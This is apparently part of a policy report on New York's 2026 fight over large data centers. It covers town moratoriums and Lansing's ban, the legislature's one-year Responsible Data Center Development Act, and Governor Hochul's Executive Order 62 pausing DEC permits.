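While legislators debated S9144, developers were planning large data centers across upstate New York, and town boards had to decide how to respond. The table lists seven of these projects. Most of the details come from the Rockefeller Institute's June survey, updated where a town or company has acted since.

| Place | Developer or project | Site | Power | Status |
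|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massena, St. Lawrence County | North Country Colocation Services | Beside a former Alcoa aluminum smelter | 635 MW | Town board rejected a moratorium in September |
| STAMP, Genesee County | Stream US Data Centers | Industrial park bordering the Tonawanda Seneca Nation | 500 MW | County agency leads the environmental review; land sale due to close by March 2027 |
| Lansing, Tompkins County | TeraWulf | Former coal-fired power plant on Cayuga Lake | Up to about 300 MW | Town board voted for a ban in November, but may need a fourth vote |
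| Town of Tonawanda, Erie County | Riverview Innovation & Technology Campus | Former Tonawanda Coke plant | 300 MW | One-year town moratorium since August |
| Lysander, Onondaga County | Ranalli Lysander Data Center | 120-acre campus | 300 MW | Six-month town moratorium from May |
| Ilion, Herkimer County | Turin Hoefler Avenue LLC | Part of the former Remington Arms factory | 200 MW | Developer had applied to a state cleanup program by June |
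| Albany | Guild Ventures | Former convent and school | 180 MW | No permit applications by early June |

At full size, the seven proposed data centers would draw 2,415 MW, most of the 2,880 MW that NYISO expects from all new large loads by 2040. If that forecast is right, some of them will probably be built smaller or not at all, even without a moratorium.

### What developers promised and neighbors feared

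The developer in Ilion promises more than 274 permanent jobs and more than 1,000 construction jobs, but the data center would account for only some of them because the development also includes housing and shops. In Niagara Falls, another developer proposes a $1.5 billion data center on 53 acres. *Niagara Falls Project Answers the Concerns Behind New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Parlato, 2026), a sympathetic account, puts the benefits at 550 permanent jobs and $414 million for the city. That is about $2.7 million of investment per permanent job, roughly half the figure for the project in Jay, Maine, so the city should ask what work the 550 employees would do.

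The developer of the Albany project calls it an "edge" data center, which serves nearby customers, and says it is not a hyperscale site. S9144 would still have applied to it, since 180 MW is nine times the bill's threshold.

Several of the developers want to reuse old industrial land, which spares farmland but raises concerns about pollution. Hundreds of people attended a meeting about the Tonawanda project on June 3, where they raised concerns about noise, electricity bills, and pollution that the coke plant might have left behind. One resident compared the plan to Love Canal, the Niagara Falls neighborhood built on a chemical dump. Massena has three federal cleanup sites, contaminated mostly by aluminum production, according to New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026).

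The Massena plan also includes 316 diesel generators, about one for every 2 MW of demand. Operators have to test backup generators even if the power never fails. If the company tested each one separately for an hour a month, a generator would be running for more than ten hours a day on average. Testing several at once would reduce the hours of noise but make it louder.

In *WNY weighs AI data center expansion* (Kassahun, 2026), western New Yorkers who already live near a data center said they were feeling the downsides, with noise among their main concerns.

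### Towns that paused and one that refused

Lysander's town board unanimously approved a six-month moratorium on new data centers on May 7, at a meeting with more than 350 residents present. The moratorium would have expired in early November unless the board extended it.

The Town of Perth, in Fulton County, passed a one-year moratorium. Its supervisor, Greg Fagan, cited energy use and a wish for local control. The Rockefeller Institute dates the vote to June 4, 2025, but lists it among events of May and June 2026, so the year may be a misprint. The moratorium runs until June 2027 if the vote was in 2026, but ended in June 2026 if the vote was in 2025 and the town did not renew it.

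More towns followed over the summer. Tonawanda's board unanimously approved a one-year pause on AI data centers on August 3, according to WKBW's *Town of Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). In June, News 12's *East Fishkill to pass moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that East Fishkill, in the Hudson Valley, was preparing a moratorium although developers had only suggested a project there.

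On June 1, St. Lawrence County's legislators passed a resolution that affirmed local authority over data center sites and urged the county's towns and villages to consider moratoriums. The legislators chose not to impose a county moratorium, which would have had little effect because a county has few approvals of its own to suspend.

Massena, the town with the most at stake in the county, did not follow the advice. In mid-September, its board voted 3–2 against a six-month moratorium after more than an hour of public comment in a room too small for everyone who came. *A Plattsburgh man planned a data center in Chateaugay* (Russell, 2026) describes Massena officials as supporters of the project. *Take a knowledgeable look at data center* (North Country Now, 2026), a reader's letter, called it an opportunity that communities seldom get. Residents already have some experience with the developer,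 which runs a bitcoin mine in an old aluminum plant in Massena. The mine has more than quadrupled in size since 2017.

Much of the opposition comes from Akwesasne, the nearby Mohawk territory. The group Mohawks United in Safety and Health led the campaign for the moratorium. The Saint Regis Mohawk Tribal Council later formally opposed hyperscale data centers on or near its territory, citing concerns about health, water, air quality, energy use and cultural resources (Rickert, 2026, *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne*).

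The project would need about 70 percent as much power as the Moses-Saunders Dam on the St. Lawrence River produces. That percentage implies a dam capacity of about 900 MW, which matches only the American half of the dam.

### What a town moratorium can and cannot stop

A town moratorium can delay almost any project that still needs a building permit, usually while the town board rewrites its zoning. But it doesn't apply inside a village that has its own zoning, and it doesn't prevent a developer from buying land, applying for state permits or waiting in NYISO's queue.

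A short moratorium may therefore barely delay a developer. The Tonawanda project was already waiting for NYISO when the town passed its one-year pause, and the developer had described that wait as temporary. If the grid studies take another year anyway, the moratorium will have given the town time to write rules without delaying the project.

A moratorium's wording also determines which projects it covers. In June, *Data Center Moratorium Proposed in Orangetown* (Garvey, 2026) reported that the proposal in Orangetown, in Rockland County, would apply only to plans submitted after it took effect. The town board approved a moratorium on new applications in August, according to *Orangetown Board approves moratorium on new data center applications* (Gillis, 2026). S9144 would have stopped pending applications too.

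Even a town moratorium that covers pending applications usually can't stop a project that is well under way. Under New York law, a developer who holds a valid permit and has done substantial construction generally has a right to finish, even if the town later changes its zoning. Spending money on plans and consultants doesn't normally create that right.

Towns can use the same power against other kinds of development. In August the town of Carroll, in the state's southwestern corner, unanimously approved moratoriums on data centers, battery storage, green hydrogen and large wind projects (Observer Today, *Carroll approves wind, BESS, data center moratoriums*, 2026). This is awkward for supporters of S9144 who favor local control, because their plan for meeting new electricity demand depends on building wind farms and batteries.

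### Lansing's vote to ban data centers

On September 29, Lansing's board went further than a moratorium and asked its attorney to draft a ban on data centers, partly because of the state's own pause. Hochul's July order stopped DEC from issuing certain permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, but it did not stop the town's review of TeraWulf's plan. *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026) reports that officials feared the town might spend heavily on staff and consultants, then have to redo the work because of new state requirements.

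The draft defines data centers and cryptocurrency mines in the zoning code but leaves them off the list of permitted uses, which makes them illegal throughout the town. Unlike a moratorium, it has no end date. The board approved it 3–2 on November 18, the day after a crowded hearing. *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026) describes a disagreement more about method than about the project. Judy Drake and Christine Montague, who voted no, preferred a temporary pause and more work on regulation. Joseph Wetmore, who voted yes, acknowledged the possible jobs and tax revenue but doubted that the town could enforce operating conditions for years.

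Three votes may not be enough to pass the zoning change. Under New York's Town Law, a change needs three-fourths of the board, or four votes on a board of five, if owners of at least 20 percent of the affected land file a written protest. TeraWulf delivered such a protest at the hearing and said the signers owned more than the required share. The town was still checking the protest when the board voted.

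The threshold is based on acreage, so a few large landowners can raise it against the wishes of most residents. "Land does not vote, people do," an opponent of the project said in readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), a release from the local group FLX Strong. The rule protects owners from a narrow majority that wants to restrict their land, but TeraWulf's use of it could defeat a ban that supervisor Ruth Groff believed most residents wanted. If the protest holds, the board could return to a temporary pause, which both dissenters favored.

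TeraWulf's subsidiary also went to court on November 3, filing an Article 78 petition, which asks a judge to review a government body's actions. The subsidiary accuses the town of failing to answer at least two public records requests properly and of breaking the Open Meetings Law through a private email list, according to *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026). A victory would give the company documents, and perhaps evidence for a later case, but would not by itself entitle it to build.

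The company has separately threatened to sue over the ban. Its chief executive, Paul Prager, argues that it invested time and money under the existing rules and deserves a decision on the merits. That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but a weak legal claim if the company has no permit and has not started building. New York's highest court ruled in 2014 that towns could use zoning to ban gas drilling, in a case involving Dryden, next to Lansing. The ruling makes an outright ban on an industry easier to defend, but it addressed whether state drilling law overrode local zoning, not how a town must treat a pending application.

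TeraWulf has lost some trust because its plan keeps changing. According to FLX Strong, the company promised in 2025 to use no diesel generators or lake water, but told the planning board in April 2026 that it wanted six generators and up to 700,000 gallons of lake water a day for mist cooling in very hot weather. The generators would supply 15 MW, about 5 percent of the site's maximum demand, so they would keep only part of the site running in a blackout.

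*Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* reported that TeraWulf's November plan replaced four buildings with one of about 332,000 square feet. The company rules out lake water only for "routine" cooling, so a permit condition would have to specify whether very hot days count as routine. TeraWulf plans to submit updated technical studies in February.

*Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) gives the project's size as 150 MW and reports that TeraWulf has said Hochul's order will not stop it. Either size is well above the order's threshold. The company may expect to need few of the state permits that the order pauses.

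### The lawsuit over STAMP

Opponents filed the first lawsuit at STAMP. On July 1, 2025, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation and the Sierra Club, a national environmental group, sued the Genesee County Economic Development Center, which is building the industrial park. Rochester Beacon's *STAMP project faces new legal challenge* (2025) reported their claim that the agency violated the state's environmental review law when it approved nearly $472 million in tax exemptions for the earlier, 250 MW version of Stream's project. They alleged, among other things, that the agency ended its review without enough detail about the project.

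That September the agency withdrew its approvals, so the plaintiffs got what they had asked for without a ruling on their claims. WXXI News (2025) quoted the Nation's chief, Roger Hill, calling it "a huge win". The agency attributed the withdrawal to Stream's wish for a larger site rather than to the plaintiffs' claims. Stream's new plan also doubled the power and called for three structures more than 100 feet tall.

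The tax breaks Stream requested grew faster than the project's capacity. NY Renews, which opposes the project, puts the current request at $1.46 billion. That is about $2.9 million per megawatt, up from $1.9 million for the earlier version.

The same county agency is leading the new environmental review. *Genesee IDA has 'conflict of interest' in data center* (Investigative Post, 2026) reports that the agency could earn millions of dollars if its board approves the project, and that the Nation, state officials and local lawmakers had raised concerns. The agency would be judging the harm from a sale it wants to make, though it could still conduct a fair review. Rivers (2026) reported in *Today's open house about data center at STAMP will be rescheduled* that the legislature of neighboring Orleans County asked for DEC to take over the review.

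Stream is still pursuing its data center despite the state's pause. *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* (Ashley, 2026) reports that the hydrogen company Plug Power said in July its $142 million sale of land at STAMP to Stream would go ahead, with a final deadline in March. In November, opponents were still asking Hochul to block the data center permanently, according to Global Justice Ecology Project's *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (2026).

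### Why some residents wanted the state to decide

People who distrusted their local government, or had no vote in it, had the most reason to turn to the state. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation and the Mohawks of Akwesasne live beside the proposed sites but outside the towns that review them. State control would not necessarily satisfy them either. Ironcloud (2026) argued in *As Data Centers Sidestep Tribal Consultations, Tribal Nations Are Fighting Back* that New York's pause looked like accountability but did not make the structural changes needed to secure it.

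At the June meeting in Tonawanda, some residents called for a statewide moratorium so that officials could learn how similar projects had affected other communities. In Lansing, board member Laurie Hemmings wanted to wait for state regulations before allowing any development. About 200 people rallied there in late summer to urge Hochul to sign the legislature's bill.

Perth's supervisor and St. Lawrence County's legislators put more weight on local control. Local control suits a town with a settled position, but the outcome depends on who holds a few seats. A single changed vote would have produced a moratorium in Massena or defeated the ban in Lansing. S9144 would have overridden towns that support data centers, like Massena, but it would also have spared places like Lansing from having to review projects alone.

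Some legislators also had disputes in their own districts. Assembly member Bill Conrad, who represents Tonawanda, responded to the June 3 meeting by announcing that he would cosponsor moratorium legislation. The legislature passed its one-year pause the next day, so he probably had little influence on its terms. Kelles's district includes Lansing, but her campaign against energy-intensive computing began years before TeraWulf's proposal. Her Assembly bill gained more than 40 sponsors after February. Crowded meetings like Tonawanda's and the campaign's lobbying in Albany may each explain some of that growth.

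## The one-year moratorium the legislature passed in June 2026

The legislature never voted on S9144. Late on June 1, Gonzalez introduced a different bill, S10642, which combined a one-year pause on state environmental permits with permanent rules for data centers. Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's energy committee, sponsored the matching bill, A11560. Both houses passed the legislation, called the Responsible Data Center Development Act, three days later.

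### How three years became one

A late budget had left lawmakers about a week for everything else. Kelles told constituents in her New York State Assembly newsletter that, to save time, they merged language from five data center bills, three of them hers. Gonzalez lists six Senate bills in the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill to Address Sustainability, Energy* (2026), including S9144-A, her disclosure bill and a cost allocation bill that she and Barrett had sponsored.

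The act is therefore a separate bill from S9144, which kept its own number and three-year minimum and stayed in committee. The two are easy to confuse. Food & Water Watch's *One-Year Data Center Moratorium is Prudent Response to AI Industry Assault* (2026), published the day after Gonzalez introduced the act, cited organizations and small businesses that had called for "the moratorium bill" in May, meaning S9144. Gonzalez's announcement, the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), gives the act's number as S.10462 at the top and S10642 further down.

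Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie described the act as a compromise with advocates who had wanted three years, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers*. In the Senate debate, transcribed in the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026), Gonzalez said the sponsors had shortened the pause in response to "pushback". She called one year a reasonable compromise because projects spend two to five years in NYISO's queue anyway. A developer delayed a year at DEC would probably still be waiting to connect to the grid.

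By that argument, the pause would be a small burden on developers, but it would also delay few data centers for long. Its main value would be to give lawmakers time to plan before DEC approved more sites, which is how Gonzalez defended it.

She also told senators that developers would still want to build in New York a year later, because AI companies want data centers close to their users for faster responses. Distance matters much less for sites that train models, and Gonzalez herself noted that most ChatGPT responses come from Virginia.

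Politics probably played a part too. Bloomberg Government reported that Democrats wanted to respond to voters' concerns before the November election, and Heastie said lawmakers had discussed the plan with Hochul's office. The governor had not endorsed a moratorium, and a short one was presumably easier for her to accept.

### The votes

The Assembly passed the act first, 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The Senate then substituted the Assembly's bill for Gonzalez's identical one, so A11560 is the version that needs Hochul's signature.

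The better-supported count of the Senate vote is 43–17, which appears in the roll call on PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *New York A 11560*, and in TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers*. Best Law Firms gives 44–16, which may be an early count, since the Senate's secretary corrected several other tallies that day moments after announcing them.

Sixty senators voted on the act. On party-line bills that day, 38 Democrats voted against 22 Republicans, according to the transcript. Newsday fairly described the voting in both houses as largely along party lines, but at least five Senate Republicans must have voted for the act, even if every Democrat did.

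### What the pause would stop

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), DEC could not issue a permit or any other approval to a data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more for one year after the act became law. The pause applies only to DEC, so towns could still grant building permits and planning boards could keep reviewing site plans.

The pause would therefore not affect a data center that needed nothing from DEC. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told clients in *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* that the pause was "not a blanket freeze".

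The act exempts renewals and modifications of existing permits, as S9144-A did. It also exempts any large data center whose construction has started by the day the act takes effect, even if the site still needs a DEC permit. S9144 had no such exemption.

The act doesn't define the start of construction. A developer with local permits could begin work before Hochul signed and then claim the exemption. The owner of a bitcoin mine that already draws more than 20 MW might argue that the exemption also covers converting the mine for AI, since construction at the site began long ago.

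The act defines a data center differently from S9144, which could matter to a developer near the threshold. S9144 counted the power a site was capable of using, while the act counts "peak demand", which an unbuilt data center does not yet have. Kelles's summary refers to "projected" peak demand, but the act does not use that word, so DEC would have to decide whether to count a later phase of a project that opened with 15 MW. The act also combines buildings under common control only if they are "at the same site", whereas S9144 included adjacent and connected sites. The act exempts data centers that public research institutions control and use for research.

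### A report due after the pause ends

DEC would have to study the state's data centers and publish a final report within eighteen months of the act becoming law. The study would cover much the same subjects as the one in S9144-A, plus the tax breaks and discounted electricity that data centers receive and whether developers are reusing public land that is already developed. The comment period would be the same as in S9144-A, but DEC would have to hold hearings in at least five of the state's nine regions instead of all nine.

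DEC's report is due six months after the pause ends. When Senator Bill Weber, a Republican, asked what lawmakers could expect to see after twelve months, Gonzalez answered that they would have the report, but the act does not require it by then. If Hochul signed on December 31, 2026, DEC could issue permits again from the end of 2027, but its report would not be due until June 30, 2028.

A late report would not extend the pause, although it could have under S9144. If DEC took as long as it did with cryptocurrency mining, it would not publish even a draft until mid-2029, eighteen months after permits had resumed. The report must recommend laws and regulations, but the act does not order DEC to adopt any.

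### Rules that would outlast the pause

Apart from the pause and the one-time report, the act's main provisions have no end date. Several apply to data centers much smaller than 20 MW.

| Permanent provision | Smallest site covered | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing in a host community | 20 MW | At least three months before DEC issues a permit |
| Separate rates for electricity, gas and water | 20 MW | Fully in place by June 1, 2030 |
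| Benefits for host communities | 20 MW, or an expansion that adds 20 MW | PSC starts work within 90 days |
| Minimum share of renewable electricity | 5 MW | From 2030 |
| Wage, training and steel rules | 5 MW | As soon as the act becomes law |
| Energy efficiency goals | 1 MW | State sets goals within one year |

A developer could hold the required hearing during the pause, so it would not have to add to the delay. The notice to residents would have to describe the project's expected energy use, water use and wastewater, and any state or local incentives the developer had received or applied for.

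### Separate rates for large data centers

Every electric, gas and water utility would have to create a rate class for large data centers, even if it has none as customers. Data centers in that class would have to pay all the costs of serving them, including new equipment and the utility's profit on it. Utilities could not raise other customers' fixed charges because of data centers.

The PSC could not approve any rate change that a utility requested after the act became law unless the proposal included the new class. *New York State Legislature Passes Bill to Examine Data Center Impacts* (Zachary Hirschfeld, 2026), a law firm's client alert, points out that this would block rate increases until the class existed. A utility that wanted more revenue would therefore have a strong reason to act well before the 2030 deadline. The requirement is a bigger change for municipal water systems, whose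 rates the PSC does not normally regulate.

The act also orders the PSC, working with NYISO, to make large data centers pay for any increase in "commodity prices" that they cause. The PSC would have to update its calculation every year and would face the same estimation problem as under S9144's cost orders. S9144 specifically included capacity prices, but the act mentions only transmission fees, so the PSC would have to decide whether capacity counts.

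The act allows, but does not require, the state to demand a financial guarantee, such as a bond or letter of credit, to protect other customers if a project fails. Hirschfeld found that many participants in the PSC's case on large loads wanted similar safeguards, including deposits, minimum bills and penalties for developers who withdraw.

The rate provisions in S9144-A do not name the New York Power Authority or the Long Island Power Authority, so data centers that buy electricity from them might avoid the new electric rate class.

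### Renewable energy and efficiency

The act brings back the renewable quotas that Gonzalez had dropped from her disclosure bill, with a lower final target. Every data center with a peak load of 5 MW or more, including existing ones, would have to obtain these shares of its electricity from renewable sources:

- **2030 to 2034:** at least one-third
- **2035 to 2039:** at least two-thirds
- **2040 onward:** at least 90 percent

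An independent auditor would have to verify the share each year. A 200 MW data center with a load factor of 70 percent uses about 1.23 TWh a year, so it would need 0.41 TWh of renewable electricity in 2030 and 1.1 TWh in 2040. The 2040 amount is about 14 percent of what New York's wind farms and grid-connected solar farms produced in 2025.

The quotas might do little to reduce the state's emissions, because operators could meet them through contracts and the act does not require the power to come from new projects. A separate clause requires each site to generate as much renewable power on its own property as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible", a standard that is very open to interpretation.

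Weber asked why the quotas excluded nuclear power and other emissions-free sources, when the state's climate law calls for a zero-emission grid, not an entirely renewable one. Gonzalez replied that until 2035 two-thirds of a data center's power could come from any source, even fossil fuels. That is correct, but by 2040 only a tenth could. Weber's objection is a good one if the aim is to cut emissions, because a data center that ran entirely on nuclear power would then break the rule, while one that used 10 percent gas and got the rest from renewables could comply.

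The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority would have a year to set efficiency goals, including goals for reusing waste heat. According to Gonzalez's press releases, these goals cover sites above 5 MW, but the act applies them to every data center that meets its definition, which starts at 1 MW. Existing sites would have two years to comply. The act sets no specific fine for missing the goals or the quotas, whereas the first version of the disclosure bill included daily fines.

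### Community benefits and labor rules

The owner of a new large data center would have to pay for improvements in the city, town or village that hosts it. The money could buy heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents, or pay for broadband and drinking water systems. Residents could state their preferences, and low- and moderate-income households would have priority. The act leaves the amount to the PSC, so neither a town nor a developer can yet tell what the program would be worth.

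The list of eligible projects also includes power transmission and measures to reduce the data center's own noise and pollution. A developer might have to pay for some of these anyway to win local approval, so unless the PSC prevented it, the company could count ordinary project costs as community benefits. The developer would also have to fund any measures, possibly including closed-loop cooling, needed to "fully prevent" harm to local waters and wastewater systems.

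The labor rules cover the construction of data centers of 5 MW or more and expansions that bring a site up to that size. Contractors would have to pay prevailing wages, the rates the state sets for public construction work, unless the project already had an agreement with construction unions. Developers would also have to use apprentices, or provide other training in trades without apprenticeships. Building service workers would receive prevailing wages too. The iron and steel would have to come from the United States.

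### How the act compares with S9144

| Subject | S9144 as amended | The June act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | At least three years and ninety days | One year | Shortened |
| Who must stop issuing permits | State agencies, local governments and public benefit corporations | DEC | Narrowed |
| Smallest site paused | 20 MW | 20 MW | Kept |
| Sites under construction | No exemption | Exempt | Exemption added |
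| Statewide study | Required | Required | Kept |
| New environmental rules from DEC | Required before permits resume | Recommendations only | Dropped |
| Making data centers pay their costs | PSC orders before permits resume | New rate classes by June 2030 | Kept, but on a later schedule |
| Renewable electricity | DEC decides the minimum | Act sets the minimum | Made specific |
| Community benefits and labor rules | None | Required | Added |
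| Legislative findings | Ten | None | Dropped |

The act's main concession to developers, besides the shorter pause, is that permits no longer depend on finished rules. A developer could get a DEC permit in early 2028 and connect to the grid before its utility had the new rate class. The utility would later move the data center into that class, but other customers might not recover what they had paid in the meantime.

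The act is stronger than S9144 in how it sets its renewable standard. S9144 left the standard to DEC, so a slow or reluctant agency could have weakened it. The act itself sets the percentages and dates, which would apply even if DEC never finished its report.

Without the findings, S9144's disputed figures on household bills, water and electronic waste would not become part of state law. The sponsors still make some claims of this kind. In a June 5 announcement, Gonzalez put data centers at 4 percent of the country's "energy demand" and predicted that this would triple in three years. The 4 percent is a share of electricity, which is only part of the energy Americans use, and the period given for the tripling in S9144 was five years.

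### How supporters and opponents responded

Groups that had campaigned for a three-year moratorium welcomed the one-year version. Food & Water Watch called it "a prudent path", although its organizer Eric Weltman doubted that the industry could ever operate responsibly. NYPIRG called the act "the very minimum that New Yorkers deserve", NY Renews called a moratorium a common-sense step, and both urged Hochul to sign. Earthjustice argued that one in four New Yorkers could not afford their energy bills even before most AI data centers had arrived.

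The permanent rules may explain why so few supporters of the three-year moratorium complained about the shorter pause. In *New York Lawmakers Pass Sweeping Data Center Moratorium*, Alliance for Green Economy praised the pause, the clean energy standards, and the investment in host communities. Kelles, the Assembly sponsor of the three-year bill, told constituents that the act was "more than a compilation of existing bills" and would be New York's first comprehensive framework for the industry.

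Business groups reused many of their arguments against S9144 to oppose the one-year moratorium. The Digital Power Network, which represents bitcoin miners and other digital infrastructure companies, told WAMC that existing permit reviews were enough and that a moratorium would signal that New York was not open for business. DEC's report is meant to cover the combined effects that those reviews can miss.

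The law firm Cuddy & Feder was more concerned about the act's reach. It noted that AI data centers typically draw 100 MW or more, so the 20 MW threshold would also catch mid-sized sites that serve other industries, and the rules that start at 1 MW and 5 MW would cover even smaller ones. The firm predicted "an extraordinarily difficult siting and construction environment" and asked whether state agencies could achieve most of the same goals without a moratorium. The PSC could probably create the rate classes under its existing powers, since it was already considering special rates for large loads. The labor rules and community benefits would be harder to impose without a new law. Only the permanent rules would apply to a 10 MW data center, because it would fall below the threshold for the pause.

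In the Senate, Mario Mattera, a Republican and union member, warned that the act would eliminate "tens of thousands" of union jobs, but gave no source for the number. Gonzalez answered that the sponsors had consulted the building trades and added the labor standards for them, but acknowledged that the unions still opposed the bill. A one-year delay would eliminate those jobs only if developers left the state or canceled their projects.

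Mattera also asked Gonzalez why she had not proposed a study without a pause, and predicted that lawmakers would keep extending the moratorium. Gonzalez did not rule out an extension and said she could not know what the state would need until she had seen DEC's report. The act's schedule makes it difficult to wait for the report. If Hochul signed at the end of 2026, lawmakers would have to vote by the end of 2027 to extend the pause without a gap. Their regular session that year should finish in June, about twelve months before the report is due.

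## The governor's order of July 2026 and the wait for her decision on the Act

On July 14, 2026, forty days after the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, Governor Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses some state environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. The order took effect immediately. She had not yet signed or vetoed the act.

A member of Governor Hochul's staff called the Act complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with lawmakers continued, according to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a law firm's client note. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), from another firm, describes the order as a result of those talks. Foley adds that lawyers compared the order with Hochul's handling of New York City's congestion toll in 2024, when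 she suspended the program and later restarted it at a lower price. The toll was already law when she suspended it, whereas the data center Act still needs her signature.

### What the order stops

The order directs DEC to hold "in abeyance" applications for discretionary permits concerning the construction or expansion of a covered data center. DEC keeps each application but stops working on it, so the developer has no refusal to appeal. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the pause covers both future and pending applications, except any that DEC had found complete before July 14.

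An application is complete when DEC has everything it needs to begin its formal review, well before it makes a decision. Under the State Environmental Quality Review Act, an application usually can't be complete until the lead agency either rules out significant harm or accepts a draft environmental impact statement. Projects whose reviews were unfinished in July, including the data centers proposed at STAMP and in Lansing, probably missed the cutoff for any DEC permit they need.

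The threshold is based on the power a site uses or could use, as in S9144. The seven large upstate proposals described earlier are all well above 50 MW. The order mainly leaves out shared buildings of 20 to 50 MW.

The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* lists quantum computing and biomedical research among the exempt uses, along with Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to university researchers. A commercial data center would not qualify just because it rented some space to a hospital.

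### Which projects need DEC's permission

DEC does not license data centers as such, and the order does not cover local permits, so how much the order affects a project depends on which air, water and wetland permits the site needs. An AP report carried by ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), therefore overstated the order's effect by stating that no large data centers could be built in the state for up to a year.

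A site with hundreds of diesel generators, like the one proposed in Massena, will probably need an air permit. The order gives developers a reason to choose grid power, town water and batteries in place of most generators, which could reduce pollution but would not reduce demand on the grid.

How much the order stops could depend on whether it covers stormwater approvals. The order pauses only discretionary approvals, which leave room for judgment. Nearly every large construction project must follow DEC's rules for stormwater, the rain that runs off a building site, usually by filing a notice and a plan under a statewide general permit. A developer could argue that this step is ministerial, meaning DEC must accept any filing that meets the requirements, and that the order therefore doesn't pause it.

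Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists certain stormwater permits among those the order may affect. If DEC treats the general stormwater permit as discretionary, the order could hold up almost every new data center of 50 MW or more. If it does not, developers who need no other DEC permit can build with local approval alone. Construction lawyers Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, warned clients that the order "reaches further than its text first suggests".

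### Whether a court could overturn it

Davis Wright Tremaine also questions whether a governor can suspend permit processing by executive order. State law sets deadlines for DEC to handle most permit applications. If DEC does not respond to a new application in time, the law treats the application as complete, and the applicant can eventually demand a decision. A governor can direct how DEC uses its judgment but cannot normally set aside a statute, so a developer could ask a court to enforce those deadlines.

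In 1978 New York's highest court struck down an executive order by Governor Hugh Carey on financial disclosure by state employees, because the order made policy that belonged to the legislature. Hochul's lawyers could answer a similar challenge by arguing that her order only postpones decisions while the state does an environmental study.

A lawsuit could easily take a year, so a developer that expects permits to resume in mid-2027 has little reason to sue. Developers would have more reason to sue if the pause lasted longer than expected.

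### How long the pause could last

Hochul promised a pause of "up to one year" in her press release, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, but the order has no end date. The pause lasts until DPS submits a final GEIS on data centers and the accompanying findings statement.

The public comment period on the study's draft scope ended on November 4. To finish by July 14, 2027, DPS would have a little over eight months to settle the scope, write a draft, hold a hearing, consider the comments and publish the final version with its findings. DEC's study of cryptocurrency mining took about thirteen months to go from final scope to draft. At that pace, if DPS settled the scope in January 2027, it would publish a draft in February 2028.

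Under the order, a late study would extend the pause, as it would have under S9144, but permits would not also have to wait for new rules. A governor can amend or revoke an executive order without a vote, so Hochul could shorten the pause at any time and keep her political promise of a one-year limit even if the study is late.

### How the order compares with the two bills

| Subject | S9144 as amended | The June act | Executive Order 62 |
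|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest site paused | 20 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Approvals stopped | State and local | DEC only | DEC only, if discretionary |
| Pending applications | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped unless complete before July 14 |
| Sites under construction | Not exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Expansions | Allowed if they need only changes to existing permits | Allowed if they need only changes to existing permits | Paused |
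| Exempt uses | None | Manufacturing, medical care, education and some research | Manufacturing, medical care, education and some research |
| Length | At least three years and ninety days | One year | Until DPS finishes its study |
| Who could end it early | Legislature, by passing a new law | Legislature, by passing a new law | Governor |

The order is the narrowest of the three in most respects, but it is stricter than the act on expansions and on sites under construction. For example, if a developer had started building a 60 MW data center and still needed an air permit, DEC could issue the permit under the act but not under the order. DEC could permit a new 30 MW data center under the order but not under the act.

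The order directs agencies to study, advise and make proposals. Unlike the act, it creates no permanent rules for data centers, so any new charge or standard would have to come later from the PSC, DEC or the legislature.

### Cheers and objections

The order drew praise as necessary government action and criticism as a job-killing measure that would drive investment out of the state, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Opponents of S9144 had made a similar argument, though it is weaker against an order that exempts local permits and projects below 50 MW. In May, business groups had asked the state to use the PSC's proceedings for a broad review, which Hochul granted but combined with a pause.

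Not every business leader objected. Rob Simpson, who heads an upstate business group, spoke in favor of a "forward-looking framework" at a roundtable with Hochul, according to CenterState CEO's *Rob Simpson Takes Part in Gov. Kathy Hochul's Roundtable*. He compared it to the community investment deal the state had helped his region negotiate with the chipmaker Micron. He was interested in getting better terms for projects, and a permanent ban would rule out such terms.

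Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, welcomed the order as "a step in the right direction" and was encouraged that it would last until the state had finished its review. She then listed several ways in which she thought the act was stronger:

- **Size:** The act's pause starts at 20 MW, because smaller data centers can also have significant effects.
- **The study:** The act requires the state to examine electronic waste, farmland and public health as well as the subjects named in the order.
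- **Household bills:** The act requires separate utility rates for large data centers, while the order asks DPS only to consider ways of protecting other customers.
- **Lasting rules:** The act would write community investment, sustainability and labor standards into law.

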